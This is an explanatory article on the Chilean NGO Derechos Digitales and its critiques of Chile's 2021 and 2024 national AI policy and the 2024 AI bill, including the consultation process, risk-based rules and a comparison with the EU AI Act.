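# Derechos Digitales on Chile's national AI policy and AI bill

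## The organisation, the 2021 policy and how Chile makes AI rules

Derechos Digitales ("digital rights") is an independent non-profit based in Chile that works on human rights in digital environments across Latin America. It has commented on Chile's attempts to govern artificial intelligence since the government drafted its first National AI Policy in 2020. The government approved the policy by decree in 2021 and updated it in 2024. It is a strategy that guides ministries and places no duties on companies. The AI bill, which the government sent to Congress on 7 May 2024, would place duties on both companies and public bodies.

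### Derechos Digitales

Derechos Digitales dates its formal founding to 13 June 2005. Its twentieth-anniversary column, *The challenge of building the future of human rights* (2025), traces the organisation's origins to the free culture movement, which resists using intellectual property to control how digital content circulates, and to older campaigns for free software and open access to scientific literature. The first text on its website, from May 2005, explains what free software is. That same month, its founder and then director, Daniel Álvarez Valenzuela, argued that the internet could give ordinary citizens the same opportunities for free expression as large economic groups. The organisation's first big project was to bring to Chile the Creative Commons licences, standard terms under which authors let others reuse their work.

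Derechos Digitales' work on copyright led it to other subjects. Its *20 years defending digital rights* recounts its opposition to parts of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, around 2012, and a 2017 report on how openly companies in Chile handle personal information. The organisation also campaigned for more than seven years to reform the country's data protection law. The reform, Law 21.719, created the Data Protection Agency, which the 2024 bill also charged with enforcing the AI rules.

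Derechos Digitales' stated mission today is to protect and advance people's rights online across Latin America, which it pursues through research, public information and advocacy. According to its *20 years defending digital rights in Latin America*, its staff come from more than ten countries and work under two co-executive directors, the Chilean lawyer Juan Carlos Lara and the Brazilian journalist and researcher Jamila Venturini. The organisation belongs to more than 20 networks and runs two funds for other groups in the region. Its AI work is also regional, and its *Inteligencia artificial, derechos humanos y justicia social* (2025) summarises three days of debate among Latin American academics and civil society groups in Rio de Janeiro in August 2024.

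AI was already a research subject there before Chile had a draft policy. María Paz Canales, then executive director, wrote a chapter on algorithmic decision-making in Latin America, Canales (2020), in *What do we talk about when we talk about AI?*, which appeared in March 2020. When the organisation sent the Chilean government its comments on the draft policy in early 2021, it opened them with a list of its international work. The list, in Derechos Digitales' *Consideraciones críticas sobre el borrador de la Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, has four main items:

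- work with the B-Tech Project, through which the UN human rights office develops guidance for technology companies;
- a seat for Canales on a panel about new technologies at the UN Human Rights Council on 8 July 2020;
- participation in UNESCO's regional consultation on AI ethics on 4 and 5 August 2020;
- membership, again through Canales, of the World Health Organization's expert committee on AI and health since 2019.

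Other organisations' records support much of this. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network to which Derechos Digitales belongs, reported that Canales called at the Human Rights Council panel for human rights impact assessments that also cover social, economic and cultural rights. WHO says its expert group was appointed in September 2019, and ITU (2022), a publication of the UN's telecommunications agency, lists Canales among the experts on AI for health. The WHO appointment and the invitation to the Human Rights Council panel carry more weight than participation in UNESCO's regional and subregional meetings of 2020, where UNESCO counted more than 500 participants.

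### How the ministry made the policy

The policy came out of a new ministry, the Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (Ministerio de Ciencia for short). In the first half of 2019, it worked with two partner ministries to compare other countries' AI strategies, and found more than 30 AI projects under way or in design across the Chilean state. President Sebastián Piñera ordered a national strategy in August 2019, while the ministry was still setting itself up.

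In September the science minister, Andrés Couve, convened a committee of ten experts, then added two academics who had led a Senate report on the need for an AI strategy. Arancibia, Ávila and colleagues list all twelve in *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, the draft that the ministry's staff later put out for comment. Ten held university posts, mostly in computing, engineering and economics. Of the other two, María Pérez worked at Airbnb and Aisén Etcheverry headed the national research agency. Etcheverry later became science minister and presented the AI bill in 2024. A separate committee of ministries and public services worked alongside the experts.

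Public participation had two stages. During 2020 the ministry published a tentative outline, invited anyone to contribute and ran a series of webinars. By its own count, it also held meetings in every region, 69 in all, and interested groups organised 70 "self-convened" discussions. The ministry then wrote a full draft and held a public consultation on it from 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021. The headcounts below come from Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), the decree that contains the policy.

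| Activity | People, by the ministry's count |
|---|---|
| Open call on the tentative outline | more than 1,300 |
| Regional meetings | 400 |
| 15 webinars | more than 5,300 |
| Public consultation on the draft | 209 |
| Whole process | more than 8,000 |

The separate rows add up to about 7,200. Ministerio de Ciencia's report on the consultation, *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), gives "more than 7,000" for everything before the consultation, so the ministry's totals do not quite match. The self-convened meetings may account for some of the difference. It is also unclear how many people appear in more than one row.

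Between two thirds and three quarters of the participants attended webinars, which the ministry described partly as a way for people to learn about the technology. Only 209 respondents commented on a draft of the policy through the formal consultation. About 86 per cent were individuals and the rest were organisations. The respondents were not representative of the country. Seventy-one per cent were men, 59 per cent held a master's degree or a doctorate, and half lived in the Santiago metropolitan region. Nobody from the Antofagasta, Maule or O'Higgins regions responded.

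The ministry changed the text afterwards. The draft's general objective had been to "empower the country" in using and developing AI while encouraging debate on its ethical, regulatory, social and economic consequences. About 87 per cent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with this objective, but the ministry replaced it. It also cut the six principles to four, mainly by folding "safe AI" and "AI in society" into "inclusive AI". Respondents objected that the draft seemed to put buying equipment ahead of training people, and the ministry moved talent to the front of the relevant chapter.

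A committee of ministers agreed on 24 June 2021 to propose the policy to the president and to oversee it. Piñera and Couve signed Decree 20 on 20 September 2021, and the official gazette published it on 3 December.

### What the adopted policy contains

The policy uses the definition of AI from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Chile. It defines an AI system as a computational system that, given objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The policy's objective is to place Chile at the forefront of global work on AI, with a research and innovation system that contributes to sustainable development and improves people's quality of life. It covers the ten years to 2031.

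Four cross-cutting principles apply to everything in it:

1. AI centred on people's wellbeing, respect for human rights and security. Here the ministry undertakes to assess risks in data and algorithms, so as to avoid arbitrary discrimination.
2. AI for sustainable development, with social and environmental considerations.
3. Inclusive AI, which covers transparency, bias in data, gender, indigenous peoples, disability and children, as well as open public deliberation.
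4. Globalised and evolving AI, meaning that Chile aligns itself with international agreements it has signed but follows "its own path" where local needs differ.

The policy has three areas of action, which it calls axes. The first, *enabling factors*, covers talent, technological infrastructure and data. The second, *development and adoption*, includes research, business and public services. The third, *ethics, legal and regulatory aspects, and socioeconomic impacts*, is probably the most mixed, by the ministry's own account. It includes privacy, consumer protection, intellectual property, cybersecurity, gender and the effects of automation on jobs. An accompanying action plan set out 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives, with 26 billion pesos of public investment, according to a text from the ministry's southern regional office that Radio Antillanca carried at the launch.

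### From a policy to a law

Decree 20 rests on Article 32, number 6, of the Constitution, which lets the president issue regulations, decrees and instructions without a vote in Congress. A government can therefore adopt this sort of policy quickly, and a later one can revise it just as quickly, but the policy's reach is limited. On gender discrimination, for example, the ministry promises to build evaluation criteria into critical AI projects in the public sector, but promises only "recommendations" for the private sector. Chile needs a law to oblige a company to assess its system or to fine it for failing to.

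A bill from the president is called a *mensaje* (message), and one from members of Congress is called a *moción* (motion). The AI bill's main text began with Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (2024), the message of 7 May 2024 to the Chamber of Deputies, which Congress merged with a members' bill from 2023. Each bill keeps one bulletin number throughout its passage, and the message's is 16821-19. According to Senado de Chile's *Glosario Legislativo (ilustrado)* (2022), only the president may propose bills that involve public spending or public jobs, so members cannot by themselves fund and staff a regulator.

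After that the sequence is the same for every bill. Senado de Chile's *El camino de la ley en el Congreso Nacional* (2024) sets it out in 13 steps, which reduce to these:

1. The bill enters one of the two chambers, the chamber of origin, and goes to a specialist committee (13 members in the Chamber of Deputies, five in the Senate). The committee hears experts, civil society and other interested parties.
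2. The committee, and then the full chamber, vote *in general*, that is, on whether to legislate on the subject at all. If the full chamber votes no, the bill is dead for a year, although the president may take a bill of his or her own to the other chamber.
3. If the vote is yes, a period opens in which members and the government can file amendments (*indicaciones*).
4. The committee and the full chamber vote *in detail*, article by article.
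5. The bill passes to the second or "revising" chamber, which repeats the process. Any changes it makes go back to the chamber of origin. If that chamber rejects them, a joint committee of five senators and five deputies looks for a compromise, which both chambers must approve.
6. The president signs the law or returns it with observations (a veto), on which both chambers vote. The law then appears in the official gazette.

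A vote in general therefore settles very little about what a law will require. Most of the bargaining is over amendments, and the president has strong influence over it, with the power to file amendments in either chamber and to speed up a bill by declaring it urgent. Congress then has 30, 15 or six days, depending on the grade of urgency.

The constitution sets one limit on amendments: each must relate directly to the bill's "core or fundamental ideas". A substitute amendment, which replaces the whole text but keeps the bill's place in the legislative process, is harder to keep within that limit. In *Las indicaciones legislativas en el proceso de formación de la ley*, Hermosilla Torres and Jara Ahumada (2022) examine the hardest case, a substitute that arrives in the second chamber after the first has approved a different text. Such amendments are fairly common. Critics object that a revising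 chamber exceeds its role if it replaces the approved text, and Hermosilla Torres and Jara Ahumada observe a growing tendency in Congress to resist these amendments or treat them as a set of partial changes. A committee took the partial-changes approach with a reform of the Water Code. It considered the parts of the government's substitute that altered the text under discussion, and did not assume that every article the substitute omitted had been deleted.

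### Risk-based regulation and human rights duties

Risk-based regulation bans some uses of AI, places heavy duties on dangerous ones and leaves the rest lightly regulated. The rules depend more on how a system is used than on the technology inside it. Etcheverry's example, which Semanario Local reported, was that an algorithm meant to influence emotions is not the same as one that recommends music. A "high-risk system" is one whose use the law allows only if its provider or user meets specified duties. The European Union's 2024 AI Act works this way, and the Chilean bill took it as a reference for its own four levels of risk. This approach avoids requiring the same paperwork for a music app as for a system that screens job applicants, but it relies heavily on the list of risky uses and on who decides where a given system belongs.

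Human rights duties bind the Chilean state because it has ratified treaties. The Constitution also obliges state bodies to "respect and promote" the rights in those treaties as well as its own, in a passage reproduced in Laboratorio Constitucional UDP's *Comparador constitución actual y propuesta consejo constitucional* (2023). Ethical principles for AI are commitments that governments and companies take on voluntarily. Chile has endorsed the OECD's five AI principles, and UNESCO records that it was among the 193 member states that approved the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by acclamation in November 2021. Documents like these often mention human rights, as does the first principle of Chile's policy, but breaching an ethical principle does not have the same consequences as violating a right. Someone whose rights a public body has violated can bring a claim, while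 a ministry that neglects an ethical principle has, at most, failed to keep to its own strategy. Human rights treaties primarily bind states and generally apply to private companies through the laws that states pass.

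## What Derechos Digitales asked of the policy, 2021 to 2024

When the science ministry published its draft AI policy in December 2020, it asked the public to comment through an online form. Derechos Digitales filled in the form before the deadline, then sent the ministry six more pages because it thought the form left no room for a proper analysis. There it congratulated the ministry on opening the process to the public, but criticised how the ministry had organised the policy, what it assumed about AI and how it had consulted people.

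### Objectives, actions and law

The draft's general objective was to "empower the country" in using and developing AI, while its first principle was that the policy would give people a better quality of life. Derechos Digitales asked which of the two the policy was for. It also objected to naming "the country" as what the policy would empower, because people within a country have different and sometimes conflicting interests. A retailer that wants to automate its warehouses, for instance, may want a different AI policy from the one its warehouse workers want. Derechos Digitales wanted every part of the policy to serve the full exercise of people's rights.

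Derechos Digitales also complained that the "priority actions" were too vague. One of them was to form alliances in South America and carry out projects of regional importance. The ministry began its explanation by promising that the telecommunications undersecretariat would lead "multiple initiatives", which Derechos Digitales thought too vague to count as a single action. The ministry then mentioned attracting investment and adding science and technology commitments to tenders, but named no specific project. Derechos Digitales asked the ministry to describe each action briefly, name the body responsible and set a deadline, as the government already did in its open government plans.

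Some of this criticism was premature, because the ministry had said in the draft that it would add specific actions to the final version. Derechos Digitales also complained that only some areas had a target date of 2030. The ministry had set that date for the policy's objectives as a whole, though a single date ten years away is a weak deadline.

Derechos Digitales's most consequential request was to move the legal rules on how people may develop and use AI to the policy's first area of action, or axis, "enabling factors", alongside talent, infrastructure and data. The ministry had put legal rules in the third axis, with ethics and the social effects of AI. Derechos Digitales wanted to separate the rules on development and use from those that deal with AI's effects. It reasoned that the law sets binding limits and so helps determine whether a use of AI is legitimate at all. Under this arrangement,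 an AI project would need a legal basis just as it needs computers and trained staff.

### Human rights, gender and the missing diagnosis

Derechos Digitales argued that human rights should be at the centre of the policy. It pointed out that ethical principles are not universally agreed the way human rights are, and that many UN bodies have declared that human rights apply to technology. It asked for a governance system that would protect these rights in line with Chile's international commitments, and wanted companies that develop or sell AI to be responsible for protecting them as well.

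Arancibia and colleagues began the ethics chapter of the ministry's draft with the risks that some uses of AI pose to dignity, privacy, free expression and non-discrimination. The chapter's objective was governance that respects fundamental rights. Derechos Digitales and the ministry disagreed more about how to protect those rights. The ministry wanted flexible rules, an ecosystem that was "not over-regulated" and commitments from companies to good practice. It proposed using self-regulation to grade uses of AI by the danger they posed to fundamental rights. The more critical uses would need risk assessments and continuous monitoring.

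The ministry reasoned that laws are rigid and AI changes quickly. This is a fair concern, but self-regulation would let companies judge how much their own products endanger people's rights. The 2024 AI bill raised the same problem.

Derechos Digitales also wanted gender to guide the whole policy. The draft had a separate chapter on gender and split the measures to support research with a gender perspective between two objectives.

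It then argued that the draft lacked a diagnosis. Without knowing how much people in Chile already used AI, it said, the ministry could not identify the gaps its actions were supposed to fill. The draft supports this criticism. The ministry admitted that Chile had no official, reliable measure of AI adoption in industry, and only one indicator for the state. It planned to create better indicators as a first step, but had already set the goal of matching or exceeding the OECD average in both without knowing how far Chile was from it.

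This was why Derechos Digitales called the draft techno-optimist. It wanted evidence of a need that called for state action, though it did not think that supporting new AI projects was necessarily wrong. It warned against "technological solutionism", the belief that technology can solve problems that social and political systems cannot. The ministry had described AI as a "socio-technical system" that shapes society and is shaped by it, but according to Derechos Digitales, the rest of the draft made no use of the idea.

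### Alerta Niñez

The organisation's example of this optimism was Alerta Niñez ("childhood alert"), a government tool for flagging children at risk. In the draft, the ministry promised to publicise successful uses of AI in the state so that officials elsewhere could learn from them. It cited the environmental regulator, which was using AI to monitor compliance with the law, and the economy ministry, which had used it to support small businesses during the pandemic. It also cited a Ministry of Social Development system that gave early warning of children who might drop out of school.

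Derechos Digitales took this last system to be Alerta Niñez. It replied that there was no public evaluation of the programme, so nobody could claim it had succeeded, and it doubted that the tool was AI.

The ministry did not name the tool in the draft, and dropping out of school is only one of the risks children face, so it may have meant a different system. The objection about evidence holds either way, because the ministry cited no evaluation for any of its examples. An evaluation of a tool that flags children would need to show at least how often the tool misses a child in danger and how often it raises a false alarm.

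The doubt about whether Alerta Niñez is AI is less convincing. Derechos Digitales gave no reason for it. A year later, *Inteligencia Artificial y participación en América Latina* (Hernández, Canales and de Souza, 2022), a study for the organisation, listed Alerta Niñez among public projects in the region that use AI and referred readers to the organisation's own case studies of them. Whether the system counts as AI depends largely on the definition, and a fairly simple statistical risk score could meet the OECD definition, which the ministry used.

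### The consultation form

The ministry's form limited each comment to 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words. Derechos Digitales called this totally insufficient and noted that the ministry had used a form in a text file in the first stage of the process.

The form also asked people how much they agreed with each principle and objective, on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Derechos Digitales objected that people tend to choose the middle option on such scales, and that someone may agree with a concept but completely disagree with the ministry's wording.

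The results do not support the first objection. Ministerio de Ciencia published the percentages for each question, and the neutral option never received more than 14 per cent. The second objection looks stronger. The great majority of respondents agreed with the aim of "empowering the country", so the scores alone gave the ministry no reason to change it, yet it rewrote the aim after reading respondents' suggestions.

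Derechos Digitales also complained that neither stage of the process gave people a way to question the document's structure, which several of its own requests were about. Some respondents still raised the subject in comments on individual parts of the text, and the ministry moved talent ahead of infrastructure as a result. Derechos Digitales accepted that online forms are easy to use, but asked the ministry to offer other channels alongside them so that consultations did not become a formality.

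### What the ministry changed

The ministry published its report on the consultation in October 2021. In it, the ministry went through the policy section by section and described its changes. It also posted the detailed results online. Contributions were anonymous, so the ministry did not answer organisations by name, and readers cannot know whether a particular change came from Derechos Digitales. They can still compare the draft with the final policy.

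| Request | Draft | Adopted policy |
|---|---|---|
| An objective that matches the principles | "Empower the country" | Put Chile at the forefront of AI and improve quality of life |
| Human rights before ethics | First principle: AI centred on people | First principle adds respect for human rights; the third axis still begins with ethics |
| Law as an enabling factor | Data protection reform under ethics | Data protection reform under enabling factors; AI governance still in the third axis |
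| Gender throughout | Separate chapter; research measures split | Research measures combined; separate chapter remains |
| A diagnosis of AI use | Indicators to come later | More indicators and baselines, also to come later |
| Clear actions | General actions | Some actions reworded as commitments; separate action plan |

The change to data protection came closest to what Derechos Digitales had asked for. In the draft, the ministry called reform of the data protection law an overdue debt but left it near the end of the ethics chapter. In the final version, it placed the reform in the first axis and promised to learn from the EU's data protection regulation. However, this was only one law, and Derechos Digitales had asked for legal rules on AI in general to be treated the same way.

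The new objective also addresses the organisation's question about quality of life, although the ministry described the change as presentational, saying it had merged a separate "mission" and "vision". The ministry did not respond to the criticisms of the form.

### The 2022 study of participation

Hernández and colleagues then examined how far people had been able to take part in making the AI strategies of Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay. They drew up six criteria:

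- how accessible the process was;
- how much information people received, and how early;
- how diverse the participants were;
- whether the aims and rules were clear, and how satisfied participants were;
- how many people took part, and how independent they were;
- whether the government explained its decisions.

They sent a questionnaire based on these criteria to people who had taken part in each country, and filled the gaps from official documents. They also asked whether the final strategy reflected what participants had proposed. They then placed the countries on a seven-step scale, which runs from contributing to a project others have already designed up to controlling the decisions. All four reached the third step, consultation, where people can comment but have no assurance that anyone will use their comments.

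Chile did well on some points. The ministry announced the process through several channels, gave 30 days' notice of the consultation and left it open for about six weeks. It received 209 contributions, compared with 155 for an earlier cybersecurity policy. But it did not translate the draft into indigenous languages, even though ethnic bias is one of the main risks of AI, and it made no special provision for people with disabilities. It published the contributions but did not explain to participants why it had accepted or rejected them.

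The study also shows who attended the earlier meetings. At the regional meetings, academics made up 39 per cent of participants and industry 30 per cent, while the public sector and civil society together made up 17 per cent. At the meetings that interested groups organised for themselves, civil society alone made up 36 per cent.

Two of the Chilean informants were "not very satisfied" with the process and one was "somewhat satisfied". One informant complained that the questions were leading and that the consultation text differed from the one discussed with experts. Informants also thought the ministry treated technology as a matter of economics and investment, and that the final policy still dealt with data protection superficially.

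This evidence is thin and not independent. Hernández and colleagues thank only three Chileans for their help, and one of them, Patricio Velasco, worked for Derechos Digitales and was a contact for its 2021 comments. The study also contradicts itself. In the chapter on Chile, the informants say the ministry took their contributions partly into account, but in the comparison between countries they say it did not.

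Two of its criticisms are also overstated. The ministry did explain some of the changes it accepted, such as the new place for talent, though it rarely explained the ones it rejected. The study also reports that none of the four governments mentioned later stages of dialogue or review, but the ministry had said in the Chilean draft that updates to the policy should involve open public deliberation.

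### The 2024 update

The ministry began revising the policy in 2023, under President Gabriel Boric. Mediabanco quoted Aisén Etcheverry, by then science minister, as saying that new uses such as ChatGPT made it necessary to reconsider the planned actions. Her undersecretary, Carolina Gainza, said researchers at a meeting had agreed on the need for a strategy with a rights perspective. Gainza, a literature scholar, was another of the three Chileans Hernández and colleagues had thanked.

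Between June and September 2023, more than 300 people discussed the future of AI in Chile in workshops that used UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which assesses how prepared a country is to use AI ethically. The workshops took place in six regions, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026, ministra de Ciencia presenta* (2024). An online consultation from January to March 2024 drew 640 people, about three times as many as in 2021, according to Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025), the decree that contains the new text. The ministry also used recommendations from its expert committee and from a Senate working group. The decree is dated 11 April 2024, and the government presented the update alongside the AI bill in May. The official gazette did not publish the decree until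 January 2025.

The decree does not name the consultation's participants, so it does not show whether Derechos Digitales commented. Derechos Digitales did not itself make the comparison below with its 2021 requests.

The ministry made some progress on participation by holding workshops in person, before it consulted people on a text. But the online consultation covered only the third axis, and the ministry kept the three-axis structure, so people again had little chance to question how it had organised the policy. The ministry also measured their "level of agreement" with the proposed actions again.

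The third axis, renamed "governance and ethics", has ten topics, including regulation, the environment, gender, work, children and intellectual property. In her foreword to Gobierno de Chile's *Política Nacional de IA Actualizada* (2025), Etcheverry wrote that the revision concentrated on governance and ethics so that advances in AI would respect fundamental rights. The first action under regulation is to promote a comprehensive legal framework for AI. This is a clear change from the December 2020 draft, in which the ministry relied on self-regulation, and is much closer to the binding rules Derechos Digitales wanted. However, the framework remains in the third axis, and only data protection appears among the enabling factors.

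The policy's wording on human rights became weaker. In 2021 the ministry put "respect for human rights" in the title of the first principle. The 2024 title is "ethical and responsible use of AI, centred on people", and the text beneath it mentions people's "rights and dignity". Elsewhere the policy refers to "fundamental rights" and not to human rights. The legal difference may be small, since the Constitution also protects the rights in treaties Chile has ratified. But Derechos Digitales had asked the ministry to start from international human rights obligations and put ethics second, and the new title puts ethics first.

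Gender still has its own chapter, and the ministry now justifies it better. It explains, for example, that some facial recognition systems make more mistakes with women's faces, especially those of women of African descent. It also promises indicators on women's participation in AI research and industry. The first principle also includes equality between men and women, but few of the actions on infrastructure, data or business adoption mention it.

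The diagnosis is fuller than in 2021. The ministry draws on UNESCO's assessment and on the Latin American AI Index, which ranks Chile first in the region. The index comes from Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA). The ministry lists CENIA's creation among the initiatives carried out since the first policy, so the index is not an entirely independent assessment. These sources cover topics like internet speed, research and training much better than who uses AI and for what. The ministry concedes that there are still "few reliable data" on adoption and use. It nevertheless claims that Chile's future growth depends largely on AI, and it still plans to publicise successful uses in the state without requiring anyone to evaluate them first.

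The decree leaves the specific measures to a later action plan. Radio Nuevo Mundo reported in May 2024 that the plan had 177 actions, with 100 due before Boric's term ended in March 2026 and the other 77 left for afterwards. The ministry would track progress every six months. Among the examples reported, the education ministry would revise the curriculum from preschool onwards, the economy ministry would offer AI courses to small businesses, and the finance ministry would train officials in ethical AI development. This is close to the format Derechos Digitales had requested in 2021, since the examples name a responsible body and the first 100 actions have a deadline.

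## The 2024 AI bill and its European model

The AI bill that the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia sent to the Chamber of Deputies in May 2024 has 31 permanent articles. It takes most of its structure from the EU AI Act but is far shorter and leaves many details to later regulations.

### Coverage and bans

The bill covers companies and public bodies. A "provider" develops an AI system to put on the market or into service, whether paid or free. An "implementer" uses one for anything other than private purposes. Importers, distributors and the local representatives of foreign providers also have duties, and the bill calls all of these "operators". Foreign providers and implementers must comply if the output of their systems is used in Chile.

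The bill has three exemptions. The first covers national defence systems, which the defence ministry would list in a confidential resolution. The second covers research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The third covers open-source components, unless a provider sells them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system.

The bill sorts uses of AI into four levels:

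1. *Unacceptable risk.* The bill bans these uses, such as building a facial recognition database by collecting people's photos indiscriminately from the internet.
2. *High risk.* These systems pose a significant risk to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers. An example might be software on which the safety of a machine depends.
3. *Limited risk.* These systems might mislead people who interact with them, as a chatbot might. Operators must try to make clear that people are dealing with a machine.
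4. *No evident risk.* This covers everything else, probably including an ordinary spam filter.

Besides the face databases, the bill bans six kinds of system. These include systems that manipulate people into harming themselves through techniques they cannot perceive, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or poverty. The bill also bans sorting people by sensitive biometric data, or scoring them by their social behaviour or economic status, if this leads to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment. It also bans using AI to infer emotions in criminal justice, border control, workplaces or schools.

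The remaining ban covers real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that compare people's faces with a database as they walk past. The bill exempts public security and prosecution authorities, which could use such systems to prevent, investigate or punish crimes, enforce sentences and guard against threats to public security. The exception extends to *simples delitos*, the middle category of offence in Chilean law. Police would have to act "in accordance with the law", but the bill itself requires no court order and sets no time limit.

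In practice, this ban would mostly affect private operators, such as shopping centres. The EU AI Act's ban on real-time identification, by contrast, is aimed at the police, who may use the technology only to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious offences. They normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first.

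The Chilean bill's ban on inferring emotions is broader than the European one, which covers only workplaces and education. The Chilean wording is closer to the amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, before negotiations with EU governments narrowed them. The bill's definition of "significant risk" and most of its general principles also resemble those amendments, so Chile's drafters probably worked partly from an earlier European text.

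### High-risk systems and who classifies them

A high-risk system has to meet seven requirements:

- continuous risk management throughout its life;
- data governance suited to its purpose, as far as technically possible;
- intelligible technical documentation showing that it complies;
- automatic records of how it operates;
- enough transparency for operators and the people it is meant for to understand it reasonably well;
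- supervision by technically trained people;
- adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

If a system does not comply, its operator must immediately switch it off, withdraw it or recall it. Implementers must also monitor how systems perform after they go on the market.

The 2024 bill in effect has companies classify their own systems, although no article expressly gives them that task. It sets a general test for high risk and leaves the list of high-risk systems to a regulation from the science ministry. A company would have to decide whether its product matched an entry on that list, and could then sell it without having that decision approved. The Data Protection Agency could disagree later, but only once it knew about the system.

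The seven requirements apply to the systems on the ministry's list, so a dangerous use that the ministry had overlooked would apparently not have to meet them, even if it met the general test. There could also be a gap at the start, because the law would take effect on the first working day of the year after its publication, while the ministry would have 12 months from publication to issue the regulation. If the law were published in December, companies could spend most of the following year without knowing which systems were high-risk.

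A new technical advisory council would propose the list and update it at least every two years. The science minister or a delegate would chair it. Of its 15 other members, eight would represent ministries and public agencies, three would be academics, two would come from the technology industry and two from civil society. The minister would choose the seven members from outside the state. They would be unpaid, and the council could only advise. The bill does not require the ministry to consult the public on the list, a notable omission after the arguments over participation in the policy.

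### Test spaces, small firms and enforcement

Public bodies could set up sandboxes, controlled spaces where developers test new systems for a limited time under an agreed plan. Developers who followed the plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith would not have to pay administrative fines. They would still be liable for any harm they caused, and the authorities could stop a test if a significant risk remained. Small firms would get training and priority access to the sandboxes, and the state could set different standards for them on high-risk systems.

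The bill would also change copyright law to let anyone copy lawfully published works without permission or payment, provided they do so only to analyse large amounts of text, sound or images. The government presented this as an update to accommodate AI training.

To enforce the rules, the Data Protection Agency could demand information from operators, summon people to testify and open a case on its own initiative or after a complaint. It would then have six months to finish the case. The bill sets maximum fines in UTM, an inflation-linked unit that Chilean law uses for taxes and penalties:

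| Infringement | Maximum fine | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Using a banned system or putting one into service | 20,000 UTM | US$1.4 million |
| Breaking the seven requirements for high-risk systems | 10,000 UTM | US$700,000 |
| Failing to be transparent about a limited-risk system | 5,000 UTM | US$350,000 |

This list contains no fines for breaching several of the bill's own duties: following the general principles, monitoring a high-risk system after sale, and telling people about a serious incident that affected them.

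Anyone harmed by an unlawful decision of the Agency could challenge it in a court of appeals within 15 days. Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que “Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial”* (2024), the Supreme Court's report to Congress, broadly approved this procedure. The Supreme Court asked Congress to specify what kind of further appeal it would hear, and suggested letting people correct formal mistakes in their claims.

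### What Chile copied and what it left out

The bill's seven requirements for high-risk systems cover the same subjects as Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act, in the same order. The two texts differ more in the provisions surrounding these requirements.

| | Chilean bill, May 2024 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk list | Left to a ministry regulation | In the Act's annexes |
| Before sale | No assessment or certification | Assessment of conformity, declaration and CE mark |
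| Public register | None | EU database for most listed high-risk systems |
| Impact on fundamental rights | No prior assessment | Prior assessment by public bodies and some companies |
| General-purpose models | No specific rules | Documentation and copyright duties, with more for the most powerful models |
| AI-generated content | No labelling duty | Labelling duties, including for deepfakes |
| Serious incidents | Anyone may report them to the Agency | Providers of high-risk systems must report them |
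| Compensation | Special civil claim against the operator | No claim created by the Act |
| Highest fine | 20,000 UTM | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU and Chilean rules on checks before sale differ less than they appear to, because the EU lets providers do their own assessments of most high-risk systems in its annex on sensitive uses. It requires an outside body mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one. But a European provider has to complete the assessment, sign a declaration and usually register the system before selling it, which leaves evidence for a regulator to check. A Chilean provider would need technical documentation, but would not have to send it to anyone unless the Agency asked.

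The Chilean bill's maximum fine is far lower than the EU's. For a banned use of AI, a company with worldwide sales of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million in the EU. In Chile, it would pay at most about US$1.4 million for an infringement. The Agency would have to consider a company's size and sales when setting a fine, but could not exceed that limit.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write, program and answer questions in almost any field. Under the Chilean bill, a company that used one to screen job applicants might have to meet the high-risk requirements, but the company that trained the model would have no separate duty to document it or test it for dangerous abilities.

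The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these rules to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The original 2026 date has now passed, so whether the high-risk duties already bind companies depends on whether a postponement was adopted.

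### A system that scores children

Suppose a Chilean public service combines school, welfare and neighbourhood data to estimate each child's risk of harm, as Alerta Niñez did, and local offices visit the families of the highest-scoring children first. If the service developed the system for its own use, it would be both provider and implementer.

It would first have to ask whether the bill bans the system. The ban on social scoring has two elements. The score meets the first because it classifies people partly by economic status. The second is harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment. If a high score leads only to an offer of help, the system is probably lawful. If it leads mainly to investigations of poor families, those families could reasonably argue that the system is unlawful.

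The system seems to meet the general test for high risk, because a false alarm could lead officials to intrude on a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger. But the seven requirements would apply only if the ministry's list included something like it. The service would use the list to classify its own system. Calling the project a pilot would not exempt it, because the bill covers tests in real-world conditions.

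If the system is on the list, the service has to manage its risks, govern its data, keep records and have trained people supervise it. The service does not have to publish an evaluation or assess the effect on children's rights before it starts. The bill's principles call for telling people, "where appropriate", how a system reached its results, but failing to do so carries no fine.

This makes it hard for a family to complain. The Agency would resolve claims from "affected persons", defined in the bill as people harmed by exposure to an AI system. Parents who did not know about the score could hardly show such harm. Anyone, including an organisation, could report a serious incident, such as a violation of fundamental rights. The Agency could also open a case after a complaint from someone who was not affected. A family that could prove harm could sue the service for compensation and ask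 a court to make it stop.

It is less clear whether the Agency could fine the service. The bill's definitions of providers and implementers list public bodies separately from "natural or legal persons", but the bill lets the Agency punish only natural or legal persons.

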